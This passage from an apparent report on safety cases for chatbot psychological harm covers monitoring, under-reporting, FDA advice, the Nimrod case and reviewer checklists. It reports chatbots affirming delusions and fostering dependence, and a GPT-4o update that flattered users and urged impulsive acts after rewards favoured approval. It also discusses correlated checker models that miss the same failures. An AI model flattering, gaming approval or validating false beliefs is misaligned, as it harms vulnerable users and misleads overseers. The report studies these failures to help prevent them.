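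OpenAI compares detecting these signs to testing for a rare disease, where even an accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. Suppose 7,000 of the example chatbot's users show signs of psychosis or mania. Software that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags one in 1,000 of everyone else will flag 6,300 people correctly and about 10,000 incorrectly. The raw count will be more than twice the true number, and better software could halve that count even if the users' condition stayed the same.

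For this reason, OpenAI warned that its later measurements might not be comparable. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) mentions more than 900 million weekly users and new tests that simulate long conversations, but gives no new rates. Its *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) announces changes meant to help ChatGPT recognise risk that emerges over time.

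In the October document, OpenAI also estimated that a model update had reduced undesirable replies in real traffic by 65% for mental health and for self-harm, and by about 80% for emotional reliance. A safety team can act on figures about the chatbot's replies more directly than on the number of distressed users. But OpenAI published only the percentage reductions, so a reader can't tell how many bad replies remained.

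### Why these rates don't show cause

People in distress often seek out chatbots. *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) reports a study in which almost half of the severely distressed adults who used generative AI had turned to it for help. Suppose 100,000 of the example chatbot's users are severely distressed for reasons unrelated to it, and half of them tell it about their distress. The monitoring software will then find distress in 0.5% of users even if the chatbot has harmed nobody.

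The rate can also stay flat or fall while the chatbot is harming users, because those it has made worse may stop using it, go into hospital or hide their thoughts. Finding out whether the chatbot contributes to harm takes a randomised comparison as well as monitoring.

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab combined the two kinds of evidence in March 2025. The lab describes two parallel studies, an automated analysis of real use and the four-week trial that Fang and colleagues reported. The analysis covered nearly 40 million conversations and found emotional attachment mainly in a small group of people who used the voice feature heavily, according to The Decoder's *Advanced voice feature draws heavy ChatGPT users into emotional bonds, study finds*. Researchers can use that result to decide whom to study, but not to determine whether the voice feature causes the attachment.

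A developer can make such comparisons routine by extending the staggered release suggested for the memory feature to every update. If a random half of users receives each update a month early, the developer can detect a rise in affirmed suspicions, although H2 may take longer to appear.

### Disempowerment in conversations with Claude

Anthropic has published the study closest to what the example team needs. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude, between 12 and 19 December 2025. They looked for "disempowerment", in which a person comes to hold less accurate beliefs, makes value judgements that aren't authentically their own, or acts against their own values. The researchers could seldom tell someone's values from a transcript, so they mainly measured the potential for these effects.

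A small model first discarded conversations with almost no relevance, such as purely technical ones. A larger model rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on several scales and summarised the behaviour it found. Software then grouped similar summaries, which let the researchers see patterns without reading anyone's conversation. Three of the scales are close to H2 and H3. The rates are those that Anthropic gives in its own summary:

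| Scale | Moderate | Severe | Severe cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion (H3) | The AI validates questionable beliefs or leaves misperceptions unchallenged | The AI confirms delusions or invents information | 1 in 1,300 conversations |
| Attachment (H2) | The AI substitutes for a relationship | The user's sense of identity depends on the AI | 1 in 1,200 |
| Reliance and dependency (H2) | The user struggles to function when the AI is unavailable | The user can't get through a day without it | 1 in 2,500 |

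The example team could adopt these scales, but it would need to separate invented information from confirmed delusions, because only confirmed delusions belong under H3. It should also ask for closer agreement with human raters. Sharma and colleagues report that over 95% of the model's ratings fell within one level of a person's, but by that standard a rating of "moderate" is acceptable even when the person chose "severe".

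The researchers found signs that a distorted belief had taken hold, such as a user acting on it, in 0.048% of conversations. They consider this a lower bound because people who are harmed may never return to say so.

User ratings would be a poor substitute for this analysis. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received more thumbs-up ratings than average. Ratings were below average when users seemed to have acted against their own values, for instance by sending a message Claude had drafted and then regretting it. But Anthropic notes that people who adopted a false belief and appeared to act on it still rated their conversations favourably. The hazard analysis of H3 predicted this kind of misleading feedback.

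Overall rates also depend on what else people use the product for. Disempowerment potential was moderate or severe in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software development. If a million programmers joined the example chatbot, its overall rate would fall even if lonely users were no better off. The team should therefore calculate rates within personal conversations. These conversations are common. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) puts requests for personal guidance at roughly 6% of conversations. *15% of ChatGPT Chats Seek Life Advice, Internal OpenAI Document Reveals* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a New York Times report on an internal OpenAI document, which puts requests for life advice at about 15% of ChatGPT conversations. The two companies may define such requests differently, so the gap is weak evidence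 of a difference between their users.

The study rates each transcript separately, which is its main limitation for H2 and H3. A man who mentions his neighbours' signals for five minutes every other day might never have a conversation that rates as severe. Anthropic acknowledges that its safeguards work mostly on individual exchanges and can miss patterns that develop over time. To detect such patterns, the example team would have to link each user's sessions, which would make the monitoring more intrusive.

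### Why so few people report harm

Incident reports could reveal what transcripts don't, such as a hospital admission, but only if people send them. Humphreys, Gill and Ahmad (2025), in *Digital Mental Health Technology*, studied this question for the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA). They held 30 focus groups with adults and teenagers and interviewed 30 professionals, including doctors, therapists and social workers.

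Most users said they would not report harm from a mental health app, even if they recognised or suspected it. They didn't know how to, expected reporting to make no difference, or thought it would be too hard while they were struggling with their mental health. Few had heard of the Yellow Card scheme, through which the MHRA collects reports of harm from medicines and devices. Sending a Yellow Card report also brings no treatment or compensation, so the main reason to send one is to help others.

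The research drew on open discussions with 200 participants, so it can't establish what percentage of the population would stay silent. Still, the participants' reasons for staying silent apply even more strongly to the example chatbot. Many saw no risk in such apps because they would stop using one that didn't work, but a dependent user finds it hard to stop. Participants also said they would probably tell a professional who had recommended an app, but nobody recommended the chatbot to the widower.

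Under-reporting can prevent a threshold from triggering a review. The hazard log requires a review of H3 after five severe episodes in a quarter. If the chatbot causes 40 such episodes a year, twice the limit, and all of them are reported, the team should expect ten reports a quarter and will almost certainly reach the threshold. But if only one in ten is reported, the team should expect about one report a quarter, and the chance of receiving five or more is below 1%.

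The team can estimate how many cases it is missing by asking several psychiatric clinics to record whether new patients had discussed their delusions with the chatbot, then checking how many of those cases had also reached the developer. It should let relatives and clinicians send reports without an account, since under H3 they are more likely than the user to notice a problem. Participants in the MHRA research suggested that apps also check in with users from time to time, which saves people from having to find a form.

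### New harms on social media

Some people who would never fill in a form post about their experiences online. Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Move Fast and Mend Things*, used a language model to search 5.7 million Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026. The model selected 575,000 posts that seemed to describe harm or distress from AI and sorted them into 12 categories with 47 subcategories. The category "psychological distress and emotional harm" accounted for 14% of these posts.

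The method is most useful for sudden changes. About 8,500 posts described grief after a companion disappeared or changed. These posts surged in August 2025, when OpenAI launched GPT-5 and at first withdrew GPT-4o, and again in February 2026, when it retired GPT-4o permanently. Rowe and colleagues found the effect in their data within days. They also found no direct equivalent of this grief in the expert lists of AI harms they reviewed, so a team that relied on those lists could have missed it.

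Post counts can't serve as rates of harm. In a check of 50 selected posts, 15 were not about AI harm. Reddit users also tend to be younger, male and American, so a widower in his seventies is unlikely to appear there. Publicity can increase the number of posts even if harm does not increase. The example team could run a similar search every week, mainly to find complaints that its hazard log doesn't cover.

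### Advice to the FDA on mental health devices

Regulators of medical devices already expect manufacturers to collect evidence after a product goes on sale. On 6 November 2025, an advisory committee to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) discussed how this should work for generative AI devices that diagnose or treat mental illness. FDA's *Executive Summary for the Digital Health Advisory Committee Meeting* (2025) states that the agency had by then authorised more than 1,200 devices that use AI, but none for mental health. It adds that most mental health apps are marketed as wellness products, which the FDA has not reviewed.

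FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025) describes the committee's discussion of a hypothetical chatbot that doctors would prescribe to adults with major depression who weren't in therapy. Before approval, members wanted trials that compare the device with something better than a waiting list and exclude as few kinds of patient as possible. They wanted the trials to measure daily functioning as well as symptoms, and to count how often the device misses a safety event. They also wanted testing to begin under a clinician's oversight.

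FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) says that monitoring after approval "should mirror evidence generation in the premarket space" and follow trends over time. This is good advice for H2, because if a study before release measures contact with friends but the developer later tracks only hours of use, nobody can tell whether the original result still holds. Committee members also wanted manufacturers to watch for declining performance, overuse and uses outside the device's purpose, and to give patients and clinicians a clear way to report harm.

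Speakers at the meeting disagreed about whether anyone can monitor a product that keeps changing. Diana Zuckerman, president of the research organisation NCHR, thought it was nearly impossible with the FDA's resources. Michael Abrams of Public Citizen, a consumer group, wanted manufacturers to analyse possible changes in behaviour before approval, because he thought the FDA too often approves products first and evaluates problems later. Nicholas Jacobson, whose team at Dartmouth developed the therapy chatbot Therabot, proposed that developers continually test their own products while the FDA audits the process.

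Jacobson's proposal seems the most workable, but it lets the company choose what to measure. As a partial remedy, two speakers from MIT suggested that the FDA could require developers to provide an interface for independent researchers, clinicians and patients to test the model.

The committee's chair excluded general AI tools from the discussion, so this advice doesn't cover the example chatbot. Zuckerman argued that the boundary between wellness products and medical devices is flawed because a vulnerable user can move quickly from a mild problem to a crisis. The example chatbot's developer can still use the committee's methods.

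### A monitoring plan for H2 and H3

The invented plan below has two thresholds for each indicator. Crossing the first starts a review by the person named, and crossing the second reopens the safety case.

| Indicator | Review | Reopen the case | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| H2: monthly social contact among 2,000 isolated volunteers, compared with similar non-users | Below 97% | Below 95%, or contact halves for a share of users more than two percentage points above that of non-users | Product lead for memory |
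| H2: share of users who talk to the chatbot on at least 25 evenings a month | Up by a fifth | A survey of these users finds that many can't cut down | Product lead for memory |
| H2: users who write about loss after an update or outage | Twice the usual number in a week | Still twice the usual number after four weeks | Release manager |
| H3: affirmed suspicions, corrected for those the software misses | 0.7 per 1,000 relevant sessions in a month | More than 1 per 1,000 | Owner of H3 |
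| H3: severe episodes that users, relatives or clinicians report | Any credible report | Two in 12 months | Clinician outside the product teams |
| Both: users who leave for a week after the chatbot questions a belief or suggests seeing someone | Up by a fifth | Twice the baseline | Clinician outside the product teams |

Frequent evening use isn't harmful in itself, so the team would respond to it only with a survey. They would ask a sample of frequent evening users whether they have tried to cut down and who else they spend time with.

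The threshold for affirmed suspicions is practical because there are so many relevant sessions. The team earlier estimated a million a year, or about 83,000 a month. The chatbot would affirm a suspicion in 83 of those monthly sessions at the limit, give or take 18 by chance, compared with about 58 at the review threshold. The team can usually tell the two rates apart within a month, although it will miss people who express their suspicions too indirectly for the software to recognise.

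Two reports of severe episodes are enough to reopen the safety case. The plan assumes that the team hears about only one in ten episodes, so two reports suggest about 20 episodes. This threshold replaces the hazard log's threshold of five reports in a quarter. It will sometimes cause an unnecessary review, but that is much less serious than overlooking 40 episodes.

The last row covers harm from the safeguards themselves. Ni and Yang (2025), in *Even GPT Can Reject Me*, argue that when a chatbot abruptly ends an emotional conversation for safety reasons, the user may feel rejected and become less willing to seek help. They offer a concept and one user's account but don't estimate how often this happens. The team could find out by recording how users respond to each safeguard. A user who is absent for a week may have felt rejected, or may have taken the chatbot's advice and gone to stay with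 his sister, so the clinician should follow up with volunteers before changing anything.

Each person in the last column needs the power to act. The clinician should be able to stop a release or restore the previous version without the agreement of whoever is responsible for growth. In 2025, OpenAI restored the previous version of GPT-4o after an update made the model too flattering. Restoring a version may also distress people who have become attached to the new one, so the team should monitor for grief after a rollback as well as after a release.

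### What reopens the safety case

Crossing the second threshold is one reason to reopen the case. The others are:

- a new model, or a change in training, memory, tone or standing instructions
- a report of harm that matches nothing in the hazard log
- a change in who uses the chatbot or why, such as a sharp rise in nightly companionship
- outside research that contradicts an assumption in the argument
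- a change in the monitoring software

Model updates cause the most difficulty. The team can repeat its simulated conversations for each new model before release, but not a six-month study of social contact. If the developer changes the model every two months, each such study will span several versions, and the claim that isolated users keep up their contact with others will rely on evidence from older models.

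The team can apply that evidence to the new model only if it also shows that the new model is no more likely to discourage outside contact, that its tone and memory are similar, and that volunteers who received it early show no new warning signs. The claim should stay provisional until those volunteers have used the model for six months. This argument fails for a major change, such as a voice that expresses affection, so the team would then need a new study.

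In an FDA predetermined change control plan, a manufacturer describes the changes it plans to make and how it will test them. The chatbot's developer could similarly agree with outside reviewers on which changes need only new tests and which need a new study, before it faces the pressure of a release date.

When the monitoring software changes, the team should run the old and new versions on the same conversations for a month. Otherwise, if the software reports more harm, the team may not be able to tell whether the chatbot got worse or the software got better at detecting harm.

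### The privacy cost

Monitoring involves analysing conversations that people believe are private. Rowe and colleagues describe a Reddit user who had discussed intrusive thoughts with a chatbot, then deleted the history and the account, but was still terrified of being flagged by the police or of the chats leaking. Someone with that fear may stop confiding in the chatbot, and the monitoring will then miss a person it was meant to protect.

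Having software count the warning signs limits the intrusion on users' privacy, but totals can't help an individual. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a feature that lets adults name a friend or relative whom OpenAI may notify if its automated systems and trained reviewers detect a concern. This intrusion is easier to justify because users opt in, but an isolated user may have nobody to name.

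False alarms add to the loss of privacy. In the earlier example, the software wrongly flagged about 10,000 people in a week. If employees read every flagged conversation, they would needlessly read the private thoughts of about that many people each week.

For the example chatbot, automated counting across all conversations seems justified, because without it the developer would have almost no evidence about how often H3 occurs. The rule that employees read transcripts only with the user's consent needs an exception for signs of immediate danger to someone's life. The rule will bias the sample, especially for H3, since a man who thinks his neighbours are watching him is unlikely to let a company read his messages. Even a notice that software analyses his conversations may alarm him. The developer should tell him anyway, because discovering secret monitoring later would confirm his fear.

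Linking a user's sessions also creates a record of who is lonely, bereaved or suspicious, which could be used for covert steering (H1). The developer should store this record separately from sales and advertising data and bar its use in training the chatbot to sell. The developer should also delete each person's record when the period in the scope statement ends. For someone who stops using the chatbot within the first year, that is at most 15 months after they started.

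## Checking the case for weak points

Once a developer has written the argument, gathered the evidence and planned the monitoring, a reviewer has to accept or reject the safety case. The reviewer might work for a regulator, for a company that wants to offer the example chatbot to its customers, or for a part of the developer that doesn't profit from the release. Reviewers can't repeat a six-month study, so they mostly read the documents and look for places where the argument might fail.

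### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after fuel leaked onto a hot pipe. The aircraft exploded, killing all 14 people on board. It already had a safety case, which Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, condemned in *The Nimrod Review* (2009). *Normalisation of Deviance*, in the London Review of Books, quotes his findings that the case took nearly four years, cost more than £400,000 and "missed the key dangers". The people involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years.

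In a later speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), Haddon-Cave described how this happened. The military outsourced the whole case to the aircraft's original manufacturers. The people who flew and maintained the aircraft at its base didn't help write the case, and very few of them knew it existed. The people responsible signed it off during a PowerPoint session, although 40% of the risks, including the fatal one, still lacked proper controls.

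The speech also lists a dozen faults of military safety cases in general. Authors gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones. Auditors checked that the process had taken place but not whether its conclusions were right. Worst of all, authors set out to argue that an aircraft was safe and seldom asked what might make it unsafe. A chatbot developer makes the "safe anyway" assumption when it writes that millions of people have used the product for two years with few serious complaints. That is weak evidence of safety, because most people who come to harm never report it.

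### Leveson's criticism and the replies

Nancy Leveson thinks the problem is more basic than poorly made safety cases. In the slides *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems*, she argues that an engineer can always argue that a system is safe, whether or not it is. People trying to prove safety look for evidence of it and read ambiguous results in its favour, which is known as confirmation bias. Leveson concludes that certifiers shouldn't base their decision on such an argument at all. Her objection is fairly specific, because in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, Leveson (2011) uses "safety case" only for an argument for why a system is safe.

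The slides also state that the Nimrod investigation placed primary responsibility for the accident on the use of safety cases, but Haddon-Cave lists the safety case as only one of seven factors that built up over three decades. Others include poor design, earlier fuel leaks that nobody took seriously, and budget cuts. He calls safety cases "invaluable" when used properly. He recommended keeping them but renaming them "Risk Cases", writing them in-house and giving operators a major role. Britain's military regulator, the Military Aviation Authority, followed at least part of this advice. It still expects safety cases for aircraft, and its manual, *MASSC*, describes the Nimrod mistakes as pitfalls.

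Advocates of safety cases accept some criticisms of the method. In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject the charge that engineers only write them at the end of development, but they accept that confirmation bias is a credible concern and that the evidence for the method's value is poor. They add that most other safety activities have equally little evidence, so the useful question is whether safety cases work better than the alternatives. In *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, Rushby (2015) treats the Nimrod safety case as malpractice because it failed to disclose known hazards, and he expects competent management to prevent such malpractice. But good management may not be enough to prevent bias. In *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, Hobbs (2015) says researchers have shown that writing a case free of confirmation bias is extremely difficult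 and perhaps impossible.

Others doubt that the bias is unique to safety cases. In *NYTimes* (2014), a thread on a mailing list for safety engineers, Peter Ladkin of Bielefeld University asked why the assessors who certify civil aircraft don't suffer from it just as badly. In a reply in the same thread, also titled *NYTimes*, Leveson (2014) worried that regulators were setting goals before engineers had techniques for telling whether a system met them. Leveson wrote that review can't solve that problem when the methods of analysis are inadequate.

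This is the more serious objection for psychological harm. Engineers can measure how hot a pipe gets, but no trial could confirm that the example chatbot contributes to at most 20 severe episodes a year under H3 (affirming a false belief), even if an honest author and a hostile reviewer both did their jobs well. Replacing arguments with detailed rules wouldn't help much yet, because such rules are based on experience with earlier systems and may not cover the hazards of new ones, as Rushby points out. The reviewer's best response is to reject any claim that no feasible evidence could support, and ask for a narrower one. Sujan et al. (2016) suggest a similar change of purpose in healthcare, where they think safety cases might be most useful for setting out the risks rather than demonstrating that safety is acceptable.

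### Signs of a one-sided case

Signs of confirmation bias in a safety case are that every test passed, every defeater has a complete answer, every row of the hazard log is closed, and the developer changed nothing in the product as a result of the work. A log that includes a failed test, as the example team's did for H3, is easier to believe.

*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) proposes looking for weak points while the case is being written. The writer of the safety case develops one level of the argument, then looks for challenges to it before going deeper. Some challenges are evidence that a claim is false. For H2 (reliance that displaces people), a clinic might report that isolated patients saw less of their friends after they began using the chatbot. Other challenges are reasons to doubt that the evidence supports the claim, as when a fifth of the users in a study dropped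 out and nobody knows what happened to them. People from outside the project then review the argument, possibly several times during development.

Rushby also relies on outsiders, because people are much better at criticising others' arguments than their own. He recommends searching for defeaters as systematically as engineers search for hazards, and keeping a record of them. He warns against using their number as a score, since a developer could raise it by listing many similar objections that are easy to answer. A reviewer can also commission a countercase, in which someone uses the same evidence to argue that the chatbot does make isolated people lonelier. All this is possible today, though money and access are the main obstacles. The critic's fee mustn't depend on the verdict.

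### Whether the harm would have happened anyway

Many people who come to harm while using a chatbot were ill or lonely before they started. A developer that examines each report separately can use this fact to dismiss them all. Suppose 600 people have had a severe episode after the chatbot affirmed a suspicion, and such affirmation raises the risk of an episode by a fifth. Without it, 500 people would have had an episode, so the chatbot caused 100. For any one of the 600, the chance that it made the difference is

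(1.2 − 1) ÷ 1.2 = 0.17

or about one in six. An investigator who asks whether the chatbot *probably* caused each episode will answer "no" 600 times and record no harm at all. A campaigner who counts all 600 would be wrong too. Even the figure of 100 leaves out people who would have fallen ill anyway but did so sooner or more severely because of the chatbot.

This mistake appears in the hazard log as a series of reports closed with the words "existing condition" and no estimate of how many episodes to expect without the chatbot. To correct it, a developer can compare a whole group of users with people who don't have the chatbot or have a safer version of it, and estimate how much more harm occurs among the users. Developers can do this now for common harms such as lost contact with friends. Severe episodes are too rare for a trial, and a case-control study can give only a rough answer.

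The team can fix the chatbot before it has that answer. Dobbe cites Leveson's warning that investigators who trace an accident through a chain of events tend to stop at a technical fault or an operator's mistake and overlook wider causes. The alternative is to ask which safety constraint the system broke. Here, the chatbot shouldn't treat the neighbours' signals as fact, whether or not doing so caused one man's breakdown. A reviewer can therefore require the fix while the number of people harmed is still disputed.

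### Users as both victim and safeguard

Developers often list controls that work only if the user does something: notices a disclaimer, reads a reminder to take a break, changes a setting or stops. For some hazards the user is in no position to do it. Dobbe gives four conditions that any controller of a process has to meet, whether the controller is a person or a machine. A reviewer can apply them to the two users most at risk in the example:

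| Condition | The widower (H2) | The man who suspects his neighbours (H3) |
|---|---|---|
| Has the right goal | He wants the nightly conversation, not less of it | He wants confirmation |
| Can act | He finds it hard to skip a night | He could ring a friend, but has stopped trusting friends who doubt him |
| Can observe what is happening | He may not notice that he rings his sister less | He sees that the chatbot agrees, but not that it is repeating his own account |
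| Has an accurate model of the process | He may know perfectly well that it is a program | He takes the chatbot for an independent source |

If a user fails even one condition, the reviewer should stop counting that user as a control and ask the developer for a new rating that assumes the user does nothing. The developer can produce this rating immediately, but using the PsySIL scale won't lead it to do so, because the scale is based on a person in an average state of mind.

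Finding a replacement control is harder. Some controls work without the user's help, such as a memory that records who said what. Others need another person, and an isolated user may have nobody suitable. The reviewer should also be wary of incident reports that blame users for ignoring a warning. Dobbe also cites Leveson's lesson that operator error is a product of the operator's working environment, so a warning that people regularly ignore is a design fault.

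### Controls that fail together

Suppose the chatbot wrongly affirms a suspicion in 1 of every 100 relevant sessions, and a second model checks its replies and misses 1 failure in 20. The developer multiplies the two figures and reports that 1 relevant session in 2,000 goes wrong, which is half the H3 limit of 1 in 1,000.

The multiplication is valid only if the two models fail independently. If they are similar, the checker might miss half of the chatbot's failures, and the rate would be 1 in 200, five times the limit. Engineers have long recognised this problem. *Safety Case Development* gives the example of a design with two parallel channels, which meets its safety requirements only if the channels fail independently. The developer has to support the claim of independence by analysing faults the channels could share.

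In a GSN diagram, the weakness appears as two controls side by side under one goal, with no record of what they have in common. The reviewer can ask which model and training data the chatbot, the checker, the simulated users and the grader each use, and which company made them. If all four use the same model, their agreement is weak evidence.

Clinicians can partly fix this now by counting the failures the checker missed in a random sample of real sessions, though this takes a lot of reading. Full independence isn't possible, because even another company's model has probably learned from similar text and human ratings. Simple software rules cover less and human readers are slower, but both tend to fail for different reasons than a model does.

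### Values presented as measurements

In the worked argument for H2, isolated users had 98% as much social contact as similar non-users, give or take two percentage points. The true figure could be as low as 96%, which passes the limit of 95% but would fail a limit of 97%. The verdict therefore depends on the choice of limit, which is a value judgement, as well as on the measurement.

Every limit on acceptable risk contains a value judgement, which becomes a problem when readers can't see it. Typical signs of a hidden judgement are the words "acceptable" and "negligible", or a threshold with no mention of who chose it. Value judgements can also enter earlier, through the grader's instructions. If the instructions list "I'll be thinking of you" as harmless, someone has already decided how affectionate a chatbot may be, and the failure rate depends on that decision.

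A reviewer can test a disputed figure by asking whether more data would end the disagreement. If it wouldn't, the dispute is about values. The developer should then state who set the limit, when, and who objected, and show the result under a stricter and a looser limit. This takes almost no work. If there is no public standard to compare the limit with, the reviewer also has to judge whether the people who bear the risk had a real say in setting it.

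### Safeguards that do harm

When a chatbot detects a crisis, it may stop the conversation and show a helpline number. Ni and Yang describe a post on RedNote, a Chinese social network, by a user who had felt "100% unconditional empathy" from a chatbot. An automated warning about severe distress then interrupted the conversation and left the user distressed, isolated and disoriented. Ni and Yang call this "abrupt refusal secondary harm". They compare it to a therapist ending treatment without a transition, which the profession regards as abandonment. A clinician who restricts a patient in a crisis normally explains why and stays involved, but a scripted refusal leaves the person to face the crisis alone.

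Because such harm is possible, a reviewer has reason not to accept a safeguard's reliability as proof that it works. In the monitoring example, software correctly flagged 6,300 distressed users in a week and wrongly flagged about 10,000 others. Suppose the chatbot cut off all 16,300. If this prevented serious harm to 1 in 100 of the distressed users, it would help 63 people. If it also seriously harmed 1 in 200 of everyone cut off, it would hurt about 82, but a developer that counted only the 63 would report that the safeguard worked.

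An empty "side effect" field in the hazard log, or one that mentions only false alarms, is a sign of a weak point, because cutting someone off can hurt even when the alarm is correct. Ni and Yang observe that research on refusals mostly measures whether a model refuses and seldom how it refuses.

The proposed Compassionate Completion Standard replaces the cut-off with a series of steps. The chatbot explains its limits before any crisis arises. In a crisis, it acknowledges the user's distress, says in plain words which rule applies, and makes clear that the limit comes from its design and isn't the user's fault. It then offers at least two safe options, such as drafting a message to someone the user trusts or planning a call to a helpline, and checks that the plan suits the user.

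Nobody has tested this design hypothesis yet, and some of the suggested wording could make H2 worse. It includes an invitation to come back and keep building on the day's progress, and a line about taking the next step together. Both might comfort a user in crisis, but they would also strengthen the attachment of someone like the widower. A person in immediate danger may also need the helpline number first, rather than after several sympathetic messages. A developer could adopt the plain explanation and the choice of options today, and could compare abrupt and gradual endings in mild conversations by counting how many people then contact somebody. Evidence from real crises will take much longer to gather.

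### Reconstructing the GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was sycophantic. The company published a short statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and then a fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The reconstruction below takes its facts from OpenAI, but the safety claim and the log entry are invented. Neither account mentions a safety case for the update.

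The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day, when 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday OpenAI could see something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

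Most of the evidence before release looked good. OpenAI reports that its offline tests, including those of behaviour, gave generally positive results, and that the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Each change also looked beneficial on its own. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered malicious users and answers on high-stakes subjects such as suicide, and none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy.

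Some of the expert testers who talk to each new model before launch said the updated model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI weighed this against the good results and released the update because users had responded well, a decision it later called "the wrong call". However, the testers' warning was vague. Some were more concerned about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during the hands-on testing.

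The good results also shared a weakness. The update added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the combined changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings can favour agreeable replies. Its trial with real users relied partly on the same kind of rating, so a model that had learned to win approval would probably score well whether or not its advice had improved.

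A safety case would have needed a claim such as "the combined update is no more likely than the current version to endorse a user's doubts, anger or impulses without good reason". OpenAI had no release test that could support it, so the claim would have remained undeveloped. The matching row in a hazard log might have looked like this:

| Field | Invented entry on the eve of release |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The model agrees with users or flatters them at the expense of honest advice |
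| Cause | A new reward for user approval, combined with other changes that weaken the main reward |
| Evidence | Offline tests and user trial positive, but neither measures sycophancy |
| Unresolved warning | Expert testers find the behaviour slightly off, and nobody has established why |
| Needed to close | A comparison of the old model and the combined update for sycophancy, including long conversations with memory on |
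| Owner | A person outside the product team who can stop the release |
| Status | Open, so no release |

This row looks more obvious in hindsight than it was at the time, but the team could have written the first line before the release. OpenAI writes that staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time and that researchers were already studying emotional reliance. The last line matters most because, without a rule that an open hazard outweighs good user ratings, the company could have filled in the row and still released the update. A sycophancy test might also have missed the problem.

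OpenAI promised afterwards to add such tests and to let behaviour problems block a launch, even if the only evidence is testers' impressions and the user trial looks good. It also concluded that no launch is "small". Monitoring worked in this case, but the change was conspicuous. If the update had made users slightly more dependent over six months, a weekend of monitoring early use would have missed it.

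### Questions for the reviewer

If the answer to one of these questions is unsatisfactory, the reviewer can reject the case, accept a narrower claim (such as one that covers adults only), or accept a limited release while the developer gathers the missing evidence.

| Question | Failure it should catch |
|---|---|
| What did the developer change in the product because of this case, and which objections remain unanswered? | Confirmation bias |
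| Did clinicians, users and former users help to write it, and do the people who run the chatbot know what is in it? | Paper safety, as with the Nimrod |
| What result would show each claim to be false, and could any feasible study produce that result? | Goals that nobody can check |
| How many people would have come to the same harm without the chatbot, and how does the developer know? | Dismissing reports one by one |
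| Does each rating still hold if the user does nothing? | The victim as safeguard |
| Which model lies behind each control and test, and how many of the chatbot's real failures does the checker miss? | Controls that fail together |
| Who chose each limit, and does the chatbot still pass under a stricter one? | Values presented as measurements |
| How many people does each safeguard hurt, including those it flags correctly? | Safeguards that do harm |
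| Who can stop the release over an unexplained warning when the scores are good? | The GPT-4o decision |
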